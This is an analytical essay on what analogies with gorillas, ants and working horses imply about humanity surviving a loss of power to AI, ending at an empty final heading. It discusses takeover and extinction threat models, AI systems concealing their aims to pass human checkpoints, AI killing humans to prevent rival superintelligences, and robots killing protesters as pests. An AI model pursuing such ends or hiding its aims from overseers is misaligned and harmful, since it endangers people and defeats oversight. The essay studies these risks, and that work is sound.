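# Gorillas, ants and horses: what the analogies imply for a humanity that has lost power to AI

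## The gorilla problem: losing control is not the same as dying out

Many AI researchers expect machines to eventually surpass people at nearly every kind of thinking, a level usually called superintelligence. One worry is disempowerment, in which humanity loses the ability to command resources or steer events. Much has been written about how likely this is. A narrower question is whether, once AI has taken over most of what people do, humans would die out or survive as a marginal population, in small or large numbers, without power over their own future.

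There is no precedent for humanity losing power to machines, so people who try to predict what would follow tend to reason from how humans treat weaker animals. That record is mixed. Humans hunted some species to extinction and confined others to reserves. They pave over anthills, let the workhorse population collapse once engines did the work, and treat dogs and pigs very differently. People can therefore choose an animal that supports the forecast they want. The gorilla is the most famous choice, but the analogy is less conclusive than it seems.

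Part of the trouble is that "losing to AI" can mean at least four things:

- **Extinction.** No humans are left.
- **A tiny remnant.** A few humans hold out in places, or under conditions, for which more capable systems have no use.
- **A large but powerless population.** Millions or billions of people live on, perhaps comfortably, with no say in what happens to them.
- **A kept population.** Humans survive because whatever holds power wants them to, in the numbers and on the terms that suit it.

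The last three are all marginal populations, but they are not equally secure. A remnant survives as long as nobody bothers to destroy it, while a kept population survives only as long as someone wants to keep it.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose control to AI slowly, without a coup. Most other accounts describe an abrupt takeover by a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from what people want). Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideologies need people to spread them. If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute in all these roles, anyone who insists on keeping humans involved will lose ground to competitors who don't. Institutions will then no longer need people,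 and most of the pressure to look after human interests will disappear. Losses in one domain will lead to losses in the others, since economic power buys political and cultural influence. All this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees. In relative disempowerment people live well but lose influence. They may draw an income from capital, redistribution or a basic income while almost all economic activity comes to serve ends that have nothing to do with them. The example for culture is the Indigenous peoples of North America today. In some ways their cultures are more vibrant than ever, with more elaborate traditional art, knowledge that circulates through digital media and stronger ties between tribes, and yet they are marginal within the modern states around them. (The comparison is with the present day only. The conquest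 and epidemics that came first would make a much grimmer analogy.)

In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs, even though the economy around them is rich. AI systems might bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities, or markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive. There was a limit to how badly earlier regimes could treat their populations, because a system that failed to support its people eventually collapsed. That limit disappears once machines replace those people.

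Kulveit and colleagues then argue that because disempowerment would be global and permanent, and human flourishing requires a lot of resources in global terms, the process could plausibly lead to "human extinction or similar outcomes". This is the weakest part of their case. Survival takes far fewer resources than flourishing. A population priced out of most of the world's land could shrink enormously without dying out, so the argument seems to support a remnant, or a poor and dwindling population, better than it supports extinction. For everyone to die, something would have to ruin the last habitable places or want the last people gone.

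*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios in which humans gradually lose control for assuming, sometimes without stating it, that AI keeps progressing without interruption in the meantime. If the loss of control damaged institutions badly enough to stall the technology, AI would still depend on people, and people would keep some of their leverage.

### What Russell's gorillas lost

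Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the gorilla into this debate. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes the problem of control as retaining "absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us", and he calls this the gorilla problem. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, an entry in AI Impacts' wiki on AI risk, quotes the book's description of the problem as whether humans can maintain their "supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines of substantially greater intelligence. The NZ Herald reported that Russell told an interviewer that the apes humans superseded have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

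Supremacy and autonomy are both matters of power, and a species could lose both and still survive for a very long time. Russell's later restatement of the problem, in *If We Succeed* (2022), makes this clearer. He argues that intelligence gives humans power over other species, and that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so they will have to keep power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves. He defines power as the "ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others". A gorilla in a guarded national park has no such ability, but it is alive, and gorillas survive as a species, in reduced numbers and under human protection.

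Russell has kept using the comparison. He returned to the gorillas in a December 2025 podcast interview, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). In *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview with the German business daily Handelsblatt, he spoke of chimpanzees' position in relation to humans. His demand there again concerned control. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) should not exist until it is clear how to make it safe, in a way that convinces scientists and that the public accepts.

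When Russell does mention what happened to the animals, he mentions both survival and extinction. His *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* disputes the claim that intelligence has too many dimensions for "smarter than humans" to mean anything. He replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but that this is little comfort to the species that "survive only because we deign to allow it", or to those that humans have already wiped out.

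So the analogy can be used both by people who expect humanity to survive and by people who expect extinction. Shah, in *Can We Really Control AI?*, uses it to illustrate survival at someone else's discretion, since gorillas still coexist with people but human will largely determines their existence. A reader who expects extinction can cite the other half of Russell's sentence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It argues that such systems would very likely pursue the wrong goals and that this would be lethal, but the gorilla analogy establishes neither claim.

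### The second-species argument, premise by premise

The gorilla problem is one version of what people in the field call the second-species argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given its shortest form. AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that is scary. Carlsmith (2024), in *Gentleness and the artificial other*, likes the intuition but calls it "very far from airtight logic". AI Impacts spells out the steps:

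1. Humans dominate other species, to the point of sending some of them extinct, mainly because of superior cognitive abilities. When humans and animals want the same land, humans tend to get it, and they get it because they are cognitively more capable.
2. So if a cleverer "species" turns up, control over the future will pass out of human hands, and most of what could have made that future valuable will be lost.
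3. AI will be that cleverer "species".

The argument mentions extinction only once, as an example of what dominance has included. Its second step infers a loss of control, then adds that the future would lose most of its value, a claim the animal analogy doesn't support. No step settles whether humans would survive, and other versions in the same collection also leave this open. Richard Ngo wrote in 2020 that he feared humanity might become only the second most powerful species and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. Sam Altman, who now leads OpenAI, has written that two species which both want to be dominant are going to have conflict. His version comes closer to implying a fight to the death, but only because he adds a premise about rivalry.

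Most of the objections are to the first premise. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it is hard to say in what sense elephants have dominated moths. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, offers a closer pair, noting that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. Across the animal kingdom, then, more intelligence does not reliably bring more power. The natural reply is that intelligence may add little to a species' dominance until the species can plan far ahead, invent things and pass the inventions on, and may add a great deal after that. This is plausible, but only one living species has reached that threshold, so the first premise becomes a generalisation from a single case.

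A related complaint is that "cognitive abilities" is too broad a term, since a calculator beats every human at sums but has no power over anyone. Russell lists the calculator among arguments that "hardly merit refutation". This dismissal is a little quick, because the example shows why the relevant abilities need to be specified. Carlsmith does this by restricting his version of the argument to systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion.

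A more serious objection is that humans dominate because they communicate and store what they learn in culture and artefacts, and that the individual brain explains rather little. Carlsmith concedes much of this. Someone left alone in the wild, with no help and nothing learned from other people, would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many places. But he replies that AI agents could also form groups and build technology, that software is much easier to copy and edit than a brain, and that information passes more easily between AI systems. He adds that human organisations stay within the limits of human ability and under the guidance of human values, in ways that a fully non-human corporation would not.

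The culture objection weakens the idea that a lone brilliant mind could outwit the world. It does little damage to the argument for gradual disempowerment and arguably strengthens it. If power comes from accumulated knowledge, markets and institutions, it will tend to pass to whoever does the work of running them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to be AI.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a difference in origins. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution that produced humans, whereas humans will control many aspects of how they build and empower AI. He leaves open whether that control will be good enough, and he finds the parallels between evolution and machine learning somewhat sobering. Russell sees very little chance that developers who give machines fixed objectives to pursue in the real world can specify those objectives completely and correctly.

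Even partial influence over an AI's values could affect what happens to humans. Gorillas never had a chance to make humans care about them. People who build AI might leave it with some concern for humans even if they fail to keep control of it, but a botched attempt might leave it with something worse than indifference. This difference seems to widen the range of outcomes in both directions, though people usually offer it as reassurance.

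### Do more intelligent species usually exterminate less intelligent ones?

If smarter species generally killed off the others, human extinction would be the obvious forecast once AI became dominant. Four AI researchers (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) disputed that premise in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They accept that humans have driven less intelligent species extinct, but know of no non-human example. They also give a counterexample from the Late Devonian, when plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to bring on a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species disappeared, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

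Richards and colleagues set out the requirements for what they call "speciocide", in which one species wipes out another. The first species must compete for the same resources, hunt or over-consume its victim, or alter the climate or habitat until the victim cannot live there. They argue that AI currently meets none of these requirements. People supply AI with its energy, materials and chips, so the two are not competitors. AI cannot physically hunt anyone, although autonomous control over weapons of mass destruction would change that. Its effect on the climate is up to people. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to preserve humanity as long as it depends on people, since humans would be as fundamental to it as oxygen-producing plants are to humans.

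All of this describes a stage of development that would end, according to the essay, if machines ran the mines, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data centre construction and all the logistics in between. A superintelligent AI might then find humans unnecessary and decide to kill them. Richards and colleagues thought such automation unlikely for the foreseeable future, and they saw every major step towards it as a checkpoint where people could intervene.

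There are good objections to this argument. Companies and states have strong commercial and military reasons to automate exactly those steps. Checkpoints work only if people understand what they are checking, and a system that plans over years could conceal its aims or persuade people to let it through. Dependence also protects people only while they are needed, as it did working horses, and they might be needed for decades without having any power. The essay gives a decent reason to doubt that AI would exterminate the people who maintain it, but much less reason to expect that those people would be in charge, or that they would be safe once AI no longer needed them.

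The Devonian plants that Richards and colleagues cite do count against the idea that superior intelligence is what kills. But they also show that one group of organisms can destroy a large share of the others as a side effect of its own growth, without intelligence or hostility.

### Base rates

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) uses the animal record, among other evidence, to estimate both the chance that humans go extinct and the share of humanity's available resources that AI comes to control. It collects reference classes, which are sets of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might plausibly belong to. How often those events ended badly serves as a prior, a starting estimate to adjust in light of later arguments.

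The mean estimate for extinction by 2070 is about 0.03% to 4%, and the mean for AI control is about 16% to 26%, depending on how one combines the classes. These figures are not quite comparable, because the first is a probability and the second is an expected share. Still, the gap is large, and Freitas-Groff treats it as a distinctive result that AI control over much of the world looks far more likely than human extinction.

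The weighted averages over fifty years, broken down by class, suggest that this is the wrong conclusion to draw from the gorillas.

| Reference class | Extinction | Share of resources controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | 6.69% | 5.99% |
| Known extinction threats (asteroids, bioweapons and others) | 0.005% | no estimate |
| Earlier inventions | 3.94% | 13.67% |
| Existing AI systems | 0.07% | 30.5% |
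| Governments and corporations | no estimate | 20% |

Among species, the two figures are nearly the same. The headline gap comes from the other rows, above all from the economic weight of AI and of large organisations, and from the rarity of known threats that could kill everyone. On its own, the animal comparison gives the highest extinction estimate in the table. Freitas-Groff likewise says that the more one anchors on what humans did to animals, the more worried one should be.

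The species figure is also sensitive to the choice of comparison. About half of all megafauna species, the very large animals, went extinct shortly after humans arrived, which would be an alarming prior if used directly. Freitas-Groff knows of no other great ape that has caused an extinction, and so includes versions of the figure divided by eight, the number of great ape species, which gives 6.25%, and by 450, the number of primate species, which gives about 0.1%. As with the elephants and the moths, the choice depends on whether humans are the only relevant case or one clever species among hundreds. The average also includes invasive mammals. Each predator that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by roughly 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores did not raise it.

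The fifty-year figures for species also depend on a judgment about timing. They give equal weight to the assumption that AI would work through the equivalent of human history at computer speed and the assumption that it would move no faster than a biological species. Freitas-Groff rightly describes the whole exercise as rough. The share of species that died out is also an odd proxy for the extinction risk of one species that numbers in the billions and lives on every continent.

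Some of the underlying data suggest that an animal sharing the planet with humans is much more likely to become scarce than to go extinct. Based on their current status, about 16% of mammal species would be extinct within a hundred years. Wildlife populations have declined by an average of 69% since 1970, which Freitas-Groff classifies under "resources captured". The two measures cover different groups of animals and different periods, so they are not directly comparable.

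## The anthill: destruction as a side effect

People have made many animals scarce without targeting them, because they wanted the land for something else. This is side-effect harm, which is damage that a party doesn't want but causes while pursuing another aim. The best-known illustration in the AI debate is the physicist Stephen Hawking's anthill example.

Hawking answered questions on Reddit's science forum in 2015, as part of the *Science AMA Series*. One questioner taught AI and kept having what they called "The Terminator Conversation" with students. The teacher thought the media exaggerate the danger. In the teacher's view, software has no motives or evil intentions and relentlessly optimises a function that people wrote. The real risk, the teacher argued, is that code nobody fully understands will behave unpredictably in unusual cases. The teacher asked whether Hawking's views could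 be reconciled with this position.

Max Tegmark's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015) reprints a reply in which Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent the worry about AI and wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He argued that a superintelligence would be extremely good at achieving its goals, so people would be in trouble if those goals didn't match their own. He compared this to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who could flood an anthill without being an "evil ant-hater".

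Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, told almost the same story. In *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, Scientific American's excerpts from his conversation with the journalist David Pogue, the person in charge of the plant discovers the anthill just before turning the water on. Pogue's column from that conversation, *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* (2015), was circulating by 22 September, so Tegmark must have used the image before Hawking's answers appeared on 8 October. But Hawking spent weeks composing his answers, as UPI (2015) reported, and may have written his version first. He also sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, and the institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* repeats the ant-hater sentence almost word for word without crediting anyone. The two men evidently shared material, and the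 record doesn't show who thought of the image.

Spelled out as an argument, the remark runs roughly like this:

1. The AI's goals leave humans out.
2. Its projects use land, energy or a climate that humans need.
3. Sparing humans would cost it something.
4. So it harms them, without wishing to.

A biologist in the same Reddit session challenged the second premise, arguing that species compete for resources because billions of years of selection favoured those that reproduced, and that an AI has no such history. Hawking granted that a designed system could in principle have any goals at all. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for the view that an extremely intelligent AI would probably try to survive and gather resources whatever its goals, because both would help it achieve them. This seems right for open-ended goals. An AI with a modest goal, one that a single data centre could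 achieve, would gain very little from gathering more resources.

The first and third premises depend on each other. Most people aren't completely indifferent to ants, and an engineer who could save the nest by pressing a button would probably press it. The ants drown because saving them would take more effort than anyone thinks they are worth. If an AI cared about humans even slightly, the conclusion would follow only if sparing them took more effort than that concern justified, whereas if it didn't care at all, any effort would be enough.

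### One colony or all the ants

The analogy also implies only that humans come to harm. The flood in Hawking's example kills one colony, while ants in general are doing very well. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, discuss an estimate of 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million for every living person. Ants live in every land habitat outside the polar regions. They are small enough to live in the gaps that human projects leave, and so numerous that no dam noticeably changes their total number. Taken at face value, the analogy suggests that AI would destroy the occasional town but leave humanity as a whole intact.

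The total may be too high, though, because ants are less abundant in plantations than in forests, and Fayle and Klimes suspect that researchers have oversampled undisturbed places. It also doesn't show declines in particular species. In *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna*, Cong Liu, Evan Economo and colleagues (2025) used the genomes of museum specimens from Fiji to infer whether each species' population had been growing or shrinking. They found that 79% of the species unique to the islands are in decline. The decline began after people arrived about 3,000 years ago and sped up in the last 300 years, and the species most sensitive to habitat disturbance fared worst. Ants that reached Fiji recently are spreading. The few native species that have held steady tend to be those that tolerate farms and towns, according to the University of Maryland's *New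 Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline*.

Whether a species survives side-effect harm seems to depend on how well it copes with what the stronger party builds. Humans are adaptable and live almost everywhere, like the ant species that do well. But billions of people need an enormous area of farmland and a climate in which crops grow, so the present population looks more like the sensitive species. A severe decline therefore seems more likely than extinction.

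In a later TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Tegmark replaced the ants with the West African black rhino, which humans drove extinct without hating rhinos. This fixes the problem of the surviving ants but creates another, because poachers killed rhinos on purpose, for their horns. Those deaths were a means to what the poachers wanted, rather than a side effect like the destruction of a nest that happens to be in the way.

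### Why an indifferent AI might not stop at one valley

Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) is the main reply to the point that ants survive. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AI with no concern for any living thing would eventually use everything, including the living world, which it could burn for energy to do whatever it was doing a little faster. He recalls, from a calculation he hadn't checked in years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area.

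Soares argues that an AI would have reason to harvest the biosphere as long as it yielded more energy than it took to collect. The rest of the universe has vastly more energy to offer, but the AI could take both. It might also enclose the sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's output, and the Earth would then freeze even if nothing had harvested the life on it.

By Soares's figure, burning all life on Earth would yield about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that falls on the planet. That gives an AI little reason to do it, but a little reason is enough if the AI is totally indifferent. The Dyson sphere is a more instructive case because it shows what has been protecting ants. People need breathable air, liquid water and a growing season, as ants do, so humans have strong selfish reasons not to remove these things from the whole planet. A machine economy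 might need none of them, in which case the behavior of human dam builders would be a poor guide to how much room it would leave for humans.

Soares adds that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival to the first. Killing people could be easier than guarding against this. The anthill analogy doesn't cover this motive, because people don't flood valleys for fear of what the ants might build. Ants are safe partly because they are harmless, whereas humans might seem dangerous to an AI. One commenter on the post replied that assigning several superintelligent guards to every human would still take few resources compared with feeding the humans.

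Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI's goals match what people want), objected in the comments that Soares was making the wrong case. He thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, with a probability closer to 50% than to 99%. But he argued that an AI would gain so little by killing humans that even a faint preference for or against them would matter more than the resources. He found it much more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate than that a Dyson sphere would freeze the Earth. His leading explanation for human deaths was war between AI systems. Developing a few days faster barely matters to a whole civilisation, but in a war it could win one side a much larger share of everything, and that side might not slow down to keep the planet habitable.

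Soares answered that he had meant only to show what follows if an AI is utterly indifferent. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, although it might then prefer to build its own version of them. He also said he wasn't trying to argue with high confidence against a small human future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He argues fairly convincingly that an indifferent AI would cause human extinction, but other arguments are needed to show that an AI would be indifferent.

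### Starvation without a plan to kill

AI could harm humans as a side effect without building a Dyson sphere, and even without a single AI being in charge. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans. Four of its five categories involve an intention to kill. In the fifth, industrial growth kills humans by accident, which the paper presents as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast.

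Their story starts with language models that handle business correspondence. Humanoid robots then become common, people befriend them, and some countries grant them legal rights. By 2030 robots are joining the workforce as legal persons, and they soon become the main producers and consumers in the world economy. In more and more regions, it pays better to cover farmland with solar panels and machine infrastructure than to grow food. Pollution that is toxic to humans rises in some places because it doesn't harm the machines. People protest, but they have little money and few votes. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them as pests. Within a few years after farming ends as an industry, most of those who remain starve or die from other effects of the machine economy.

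This story carries absolute disempowerment almost to its end. It improves on Hawking's anthill by explaining how ordinary decisions about land could add up to destruction on a global scale. It is odd, though, that robots who are patient, make good friends and pledge their earnings to charity let their former owners go hungry when a small part of the land would feed them. Critch and Tsimerman say only that the moral case for preserving humans carries little political force by then. Since "most" of the remaining people die in the last step, some could still survive on land that nobody wanted for solar panels.

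### Why people don't trade with ants

Another hope is that humans could support themselves by trading with AI. The usual objection is that people don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chasing other insects off crops, or carrying adhesive to a crack in a wall. People can't force ants to do this work. Grace therefore thinks the objection is wrong to assume that ants have nothing people want, or nothing people couldn't simply take.

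She also estimates the cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need about 2 kilograms of food, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar. Foraging ants also collect food for others in the colony, so Grace raises the wage to $5 to make the work more attractive than foraging. To estimate their output, she supposes that a colony of meat ants takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, and so moves about 70 grams a day. A small cafeteria probably drops less than 50 grams of crumbs a day. The colony could therefore keep the floor clean for roughly $5 a day, which would pay for less than nine minutes of human cleaning in the United States, at about $35 an hour.

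Grace says her figures are guesses, and the wage is for a million ants, while the size of the bandicoot colony isn't stated. But her point that the work is worth more than the food would hold even if the estimate were far off. The deal can't happen because people can't tell ants what they want done or that food would follow, and an ant may lack the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. Even a very crude exchange would benefit both sides. If ants understood that leaving the house would get them a plate of honey in the garden, people wouldn't need to poison them.

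AI systems and humans can talk to each other, so Grace concludes that the analogy fails at the point where people rely on it. Her reasoning also applies to the dam, since an engineer who could speak to the ants might tell them the date of the flood, and the colony could move uphill.

But Grace concedes that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI will probably at some point do everything humans do. Humans would then have less to offer AI than ants could offer people if ants could talk. Economists would add that a party can be worse at everything and still gain from trade, though it may not earn enough to live on. Grace expects humans to keep some niche uses for a while, and she notes that even an unskilled creature can be useful by moving out of the way. That helps only if there is somewhere to go, as there would be in Hawking's valley but not on a planet without sunlight. Soares's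 reply to the hope of trade is that a sufficiently capable AI could take people apart and make a better trading partner from the material.

### Being spared and getting what one wants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines a stronger party that does care about the weaker one and works entirely on its behalf. He presents seven short "memoirs" by humans who serve ants. These humans do what the ants would want according to the ants' own concepts, rather than looking after them as a kindly entomologist would, because people usually hope to direct AI according to human concepts.

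The humans' attempts to help the ants fail in several ways. In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, but they never develop a theory of disease, so they can only watch when one wipes out many colonies. Elsewhere, they enjoy killing anteaters so much that they farm them and release each one beside a nest to spear it. In other versions, humans understand the fungus that is killing the ants but are limited in how they can help. One group is allowed only to pass on information, and ants can't understand infection. Another is allowed to take only actions that ants would recognise, so it steers sick ants away from the nest but can't use an antifungal. The colonies collapse even though the humans have done everything the ants were able to want.

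The sixth memoir has the opposite outcome. Humans spread through the galaxy for the sole purpose of keeping ants safe. They watch for new diseases, begin work on meteorites and volcanoes, and plan to move the Earth as the sun ages. The ants' survival is about as secure as any species' could be. But the humans treat the Ant Hill as sacred and won't alter it, so the ants stay on Earth, unaware that there are other planets. Perhaps they would have liked to spread to some of them, even if that meant slightly different nests, but under this arrangement no one can find out.

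Conitzer admits that the comparison is strained, because ants could never have shaped humans and because both evolved, whereas people make AI. He also considers whether AI might end up only somewhat smarter than people, in which case humans could still contribute to decisions with effort and help. He sees little reason to be confident of this, and gives quantum physics as an example of a subject that already seems close to the limit of what people can understand.

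This is compatible with Grace's point about communication, because the two concern different tasks. A bargain such as "go over there and we won't kill you" requires very few shared concepts, far fewer than choosing among futures. Humans might be able to negotiate with a superintelligence for their lives and still be unable to tell it what they would want from possibilities they can't imagine.

In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some of them would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that such questions have answers, since an ant that could understand them would no longer be much like an ant. He points out that if the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus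 their pain, it would be acting mainly on its own idea of what is good for them.

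## Horses: a population that collapsed when its work lost value

Unlike ants, horses worked for people for thousands of years, and their numbers grew as people found more uses for them. After engines took over the work, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell by almost 90% in about forty years, although nobody had set out to get rid of them. This makes horses the closest historical model for a population that lives off its work. But most economists who use the comparison are asking whether people will lose their jobs, and it takes several more steps to conclude that people would die as a result.

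### Where the comparison comes from

Sources usually credit the comparison to the economist Wassily Leontief, but disagree on whether it dates from 1966, 1982 or 1983. Leontief (1979) had already made it in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, where he discussed how tractors had replaced horses and doubted that the market would keep sharing out work through shorter hours, as it once had. He added that "human beings are not horses", because people can reason and vote.

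The 1982 date belongs to a Scientific American essay on the same theme. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes the essay's example of Adam and Eve. In it, if people suddenly returned to a Paradise where nobody had to work, nobody would earn a wage, and everyone would starve without new income policies.

The familiar wording about horses comes from Leontief's chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. He wrote that the importance of human labour in production "is bound to diminish", just as tractors had first reduced and then ended the need for horses on farms. In *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*, Edwards (2026) points out that the line in the title is a later abridgement.

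Leontief worried about income and didn't predict that people would die out. In a newsletter article of April 1983, he remarked that getting rid of horses had caused no political trouble because "horses don't vote". The chapter makes the same point with a joke that, if horses had been able to join a party, Congress could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged it to the military budget. For people, Leontief recommended shorter working hours and income transfers.

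### The American record

Writers often say "horses" when their figures include mules. USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table in the 1959 farm census, combines horses, mules, donkeys and burros, and notes that the years are not fully comparable. The total rose fivefold from 1840 to 1900. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), give a sixfold rise for the same period, which is closer to the increase from 1840 to 1920.

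The date when the horse population peaked depends on which animals one counts. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), put the peak on farms in 1918. The number of horses kept away from farms fell from 3.5 million in 1910 to 2.1 million in 1920. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *You are not a horse* (2026), gives a figure of 27.3 million "horses" for 1920, which appears to be the sum of the farm and off-farm figures, including mules.

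| Year | Number | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 million | Horses and mules, farm census |
| 1900 | 21.5 million | Horses and mules, farm census |
| 1918 | 26.7 million | Horses and mules on farms |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | Horses and mules, farm census |
| 1920 | 27.3 million | Horses and mules, on and off farms |
| 1959 | 2.9 million | Horses and mules, farm census |
| 2003 | 9.2 million | Horses only, industry survey |
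| 2012 | 3.6 million | Horses and ponies on farms |

Between the farm censuses of 1920 and 1959, the number fell by 88%. The 2003 figure comes from a survey that Kilby (2007) considers the most complete of several conflicting counts in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*. The 2012 figure comes from USDA. The two most recent figures differ so much mainly because many riding horses live on properties that the farm census doesn't cover.

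### Why railways helped horses and engines didn't

Railways increased the demand for horses, even though a train can do the work of a great many coaches and wagons. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution who has written a paper on the obsolescence of the horse, explains that trains took over the long journeys but increased traffic so much that the extra demand for short trips more than made up for the loss. Railway companies themselves needed horses to move cars around wherever there was no line. Predictions that canals, railways or even bicycles would make horses obsolete were wrong for a long time.

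A machine that does part of a job can raise demand for whoever does the rest. But over decades, the internal combustion engine came to do nearly all of the work horses did, and from then on a growing economy created little new work for them. Olmstead and Rhode describe the first gasoline tractors as behemoths that could plough a field but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. The first general-purpose tractor that could do both went on sale in 1924, and rubber tyres made tractors much better at hauling in the 1930s. Even in 1940, more than half of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. But tractors already supplied about 65% of the horsepower on farms, and by 1960 that share had reached 97%.

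A farmer in 1915 could have correctly decided that a particular tractor couldn't replace his horses, but that didn't mean horses had a secure future.

### When work no longer pays for upkeep

A farmer who keeps a horse purely for work will keep it only as long as its work is worth more than its upkeep. A mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, according to Olmstead and Rhode. In 1915, horses and mules across the country took up about 93 million acres of cropland, and farm animals also grazed some 80 million acres of pasture. That land could have fed people or cattle instead, so a horse's upkeep included an opportunity cost, which was the income the farmer could have earned from the best other use of the land that fed it.

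Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a horse does work worth $10 a day and costs $6 a day to keep, so its owner gains $4 a day. Then tractors make ploughing so cheap that the same work is worth only $4 a day. The horse is as strong as before, but keeping it now loses its owner $2 a day.

Tractors freed land and probably pushed crop prices down, so cheaper feed could have closed part of this gap. But someone still had to feed, clean and harness the animals. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates that by 1944 tractors saved farmers 760 million hours a year of animal care, on top of 940 million hours of field work. In his 1983 chapter, Leontief adds that smaller rations could delay the switch to tractors, just as lower wages can delay automation, but only for a while. Tractors could keep improving, but there is a limit to how little a horse or a worker can live on.

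Economists often reply with comparative advantage, the principle that each party gains by doing what it is relatively best at, even if the other party is better at everything. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or inspect 20 houses, while a person can write one report or inspect one house. In the time it takes to inspect a house, the AI could write five reports, but the person could write only one. If the person does the inspections and the AI gives the person three reports for each, both gain.

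That remains true however good the AI gets, as long as the person and the AI have different relative strengths. But the principle only guarantees that the person will earn between one and five reports an hour, and once AI can write millions of reports, five may be worth less than the price of lunch. Similarly, the horse in the earlier example can still do $4 worth of work a day, but its upkeep costs $6.

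Trade also leaves people better off only compared with not trading. Someone who owns a field can turn down a bad offer and grow potatoes, but someone without land may have nothing to fall back on. Horses were even worse off, because they owned nothing and their owners made the decisions.

In *What would “peak human” look like?*, the economist Brad DeLong complains that economists who promise people steady work rarely discuss horses. The usual argument is that machines make goods cheaper, so consumers can spend the money they save on other things, which creates new jobs. DeLong points out that an economist a century ago could have used the same argument to conclude that horses would always earn their keep.

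### Lost jobs and lost lives

An owner who loses money on a horse can let it grow old in a field and not breed another, rather than kill it. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, compared the yearly drop in the number of these animals on farms with the number slaughtered under federal inspection. The number slaughtered equaled 6% of the drop in 1940 and about 49% in 1956, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food. These figures leave out slaughter outside federal inspection, and they begin after the population had fallen by 44% from its 1920 level. Still, they suggest that much of the decline happened because old animals died and farmers didn't replace them.

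A human population couldn't shrink as quickly through lower birth rates alone. The horse population fell 88% in about forty years, which is longer than most horses live. Even if people stopped having children altogether, most of today's young people would still be alive in forty years, so an 88% fall in that time would require an enormous number of early deaths.

Losing a job doesn't by itself threaten a person's life. Most children and pensioners do no paid work and live on what their families, their savings or the state provide. Mass unemployment would become deadly only if these sources of support failed too.

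### The argument for extinction

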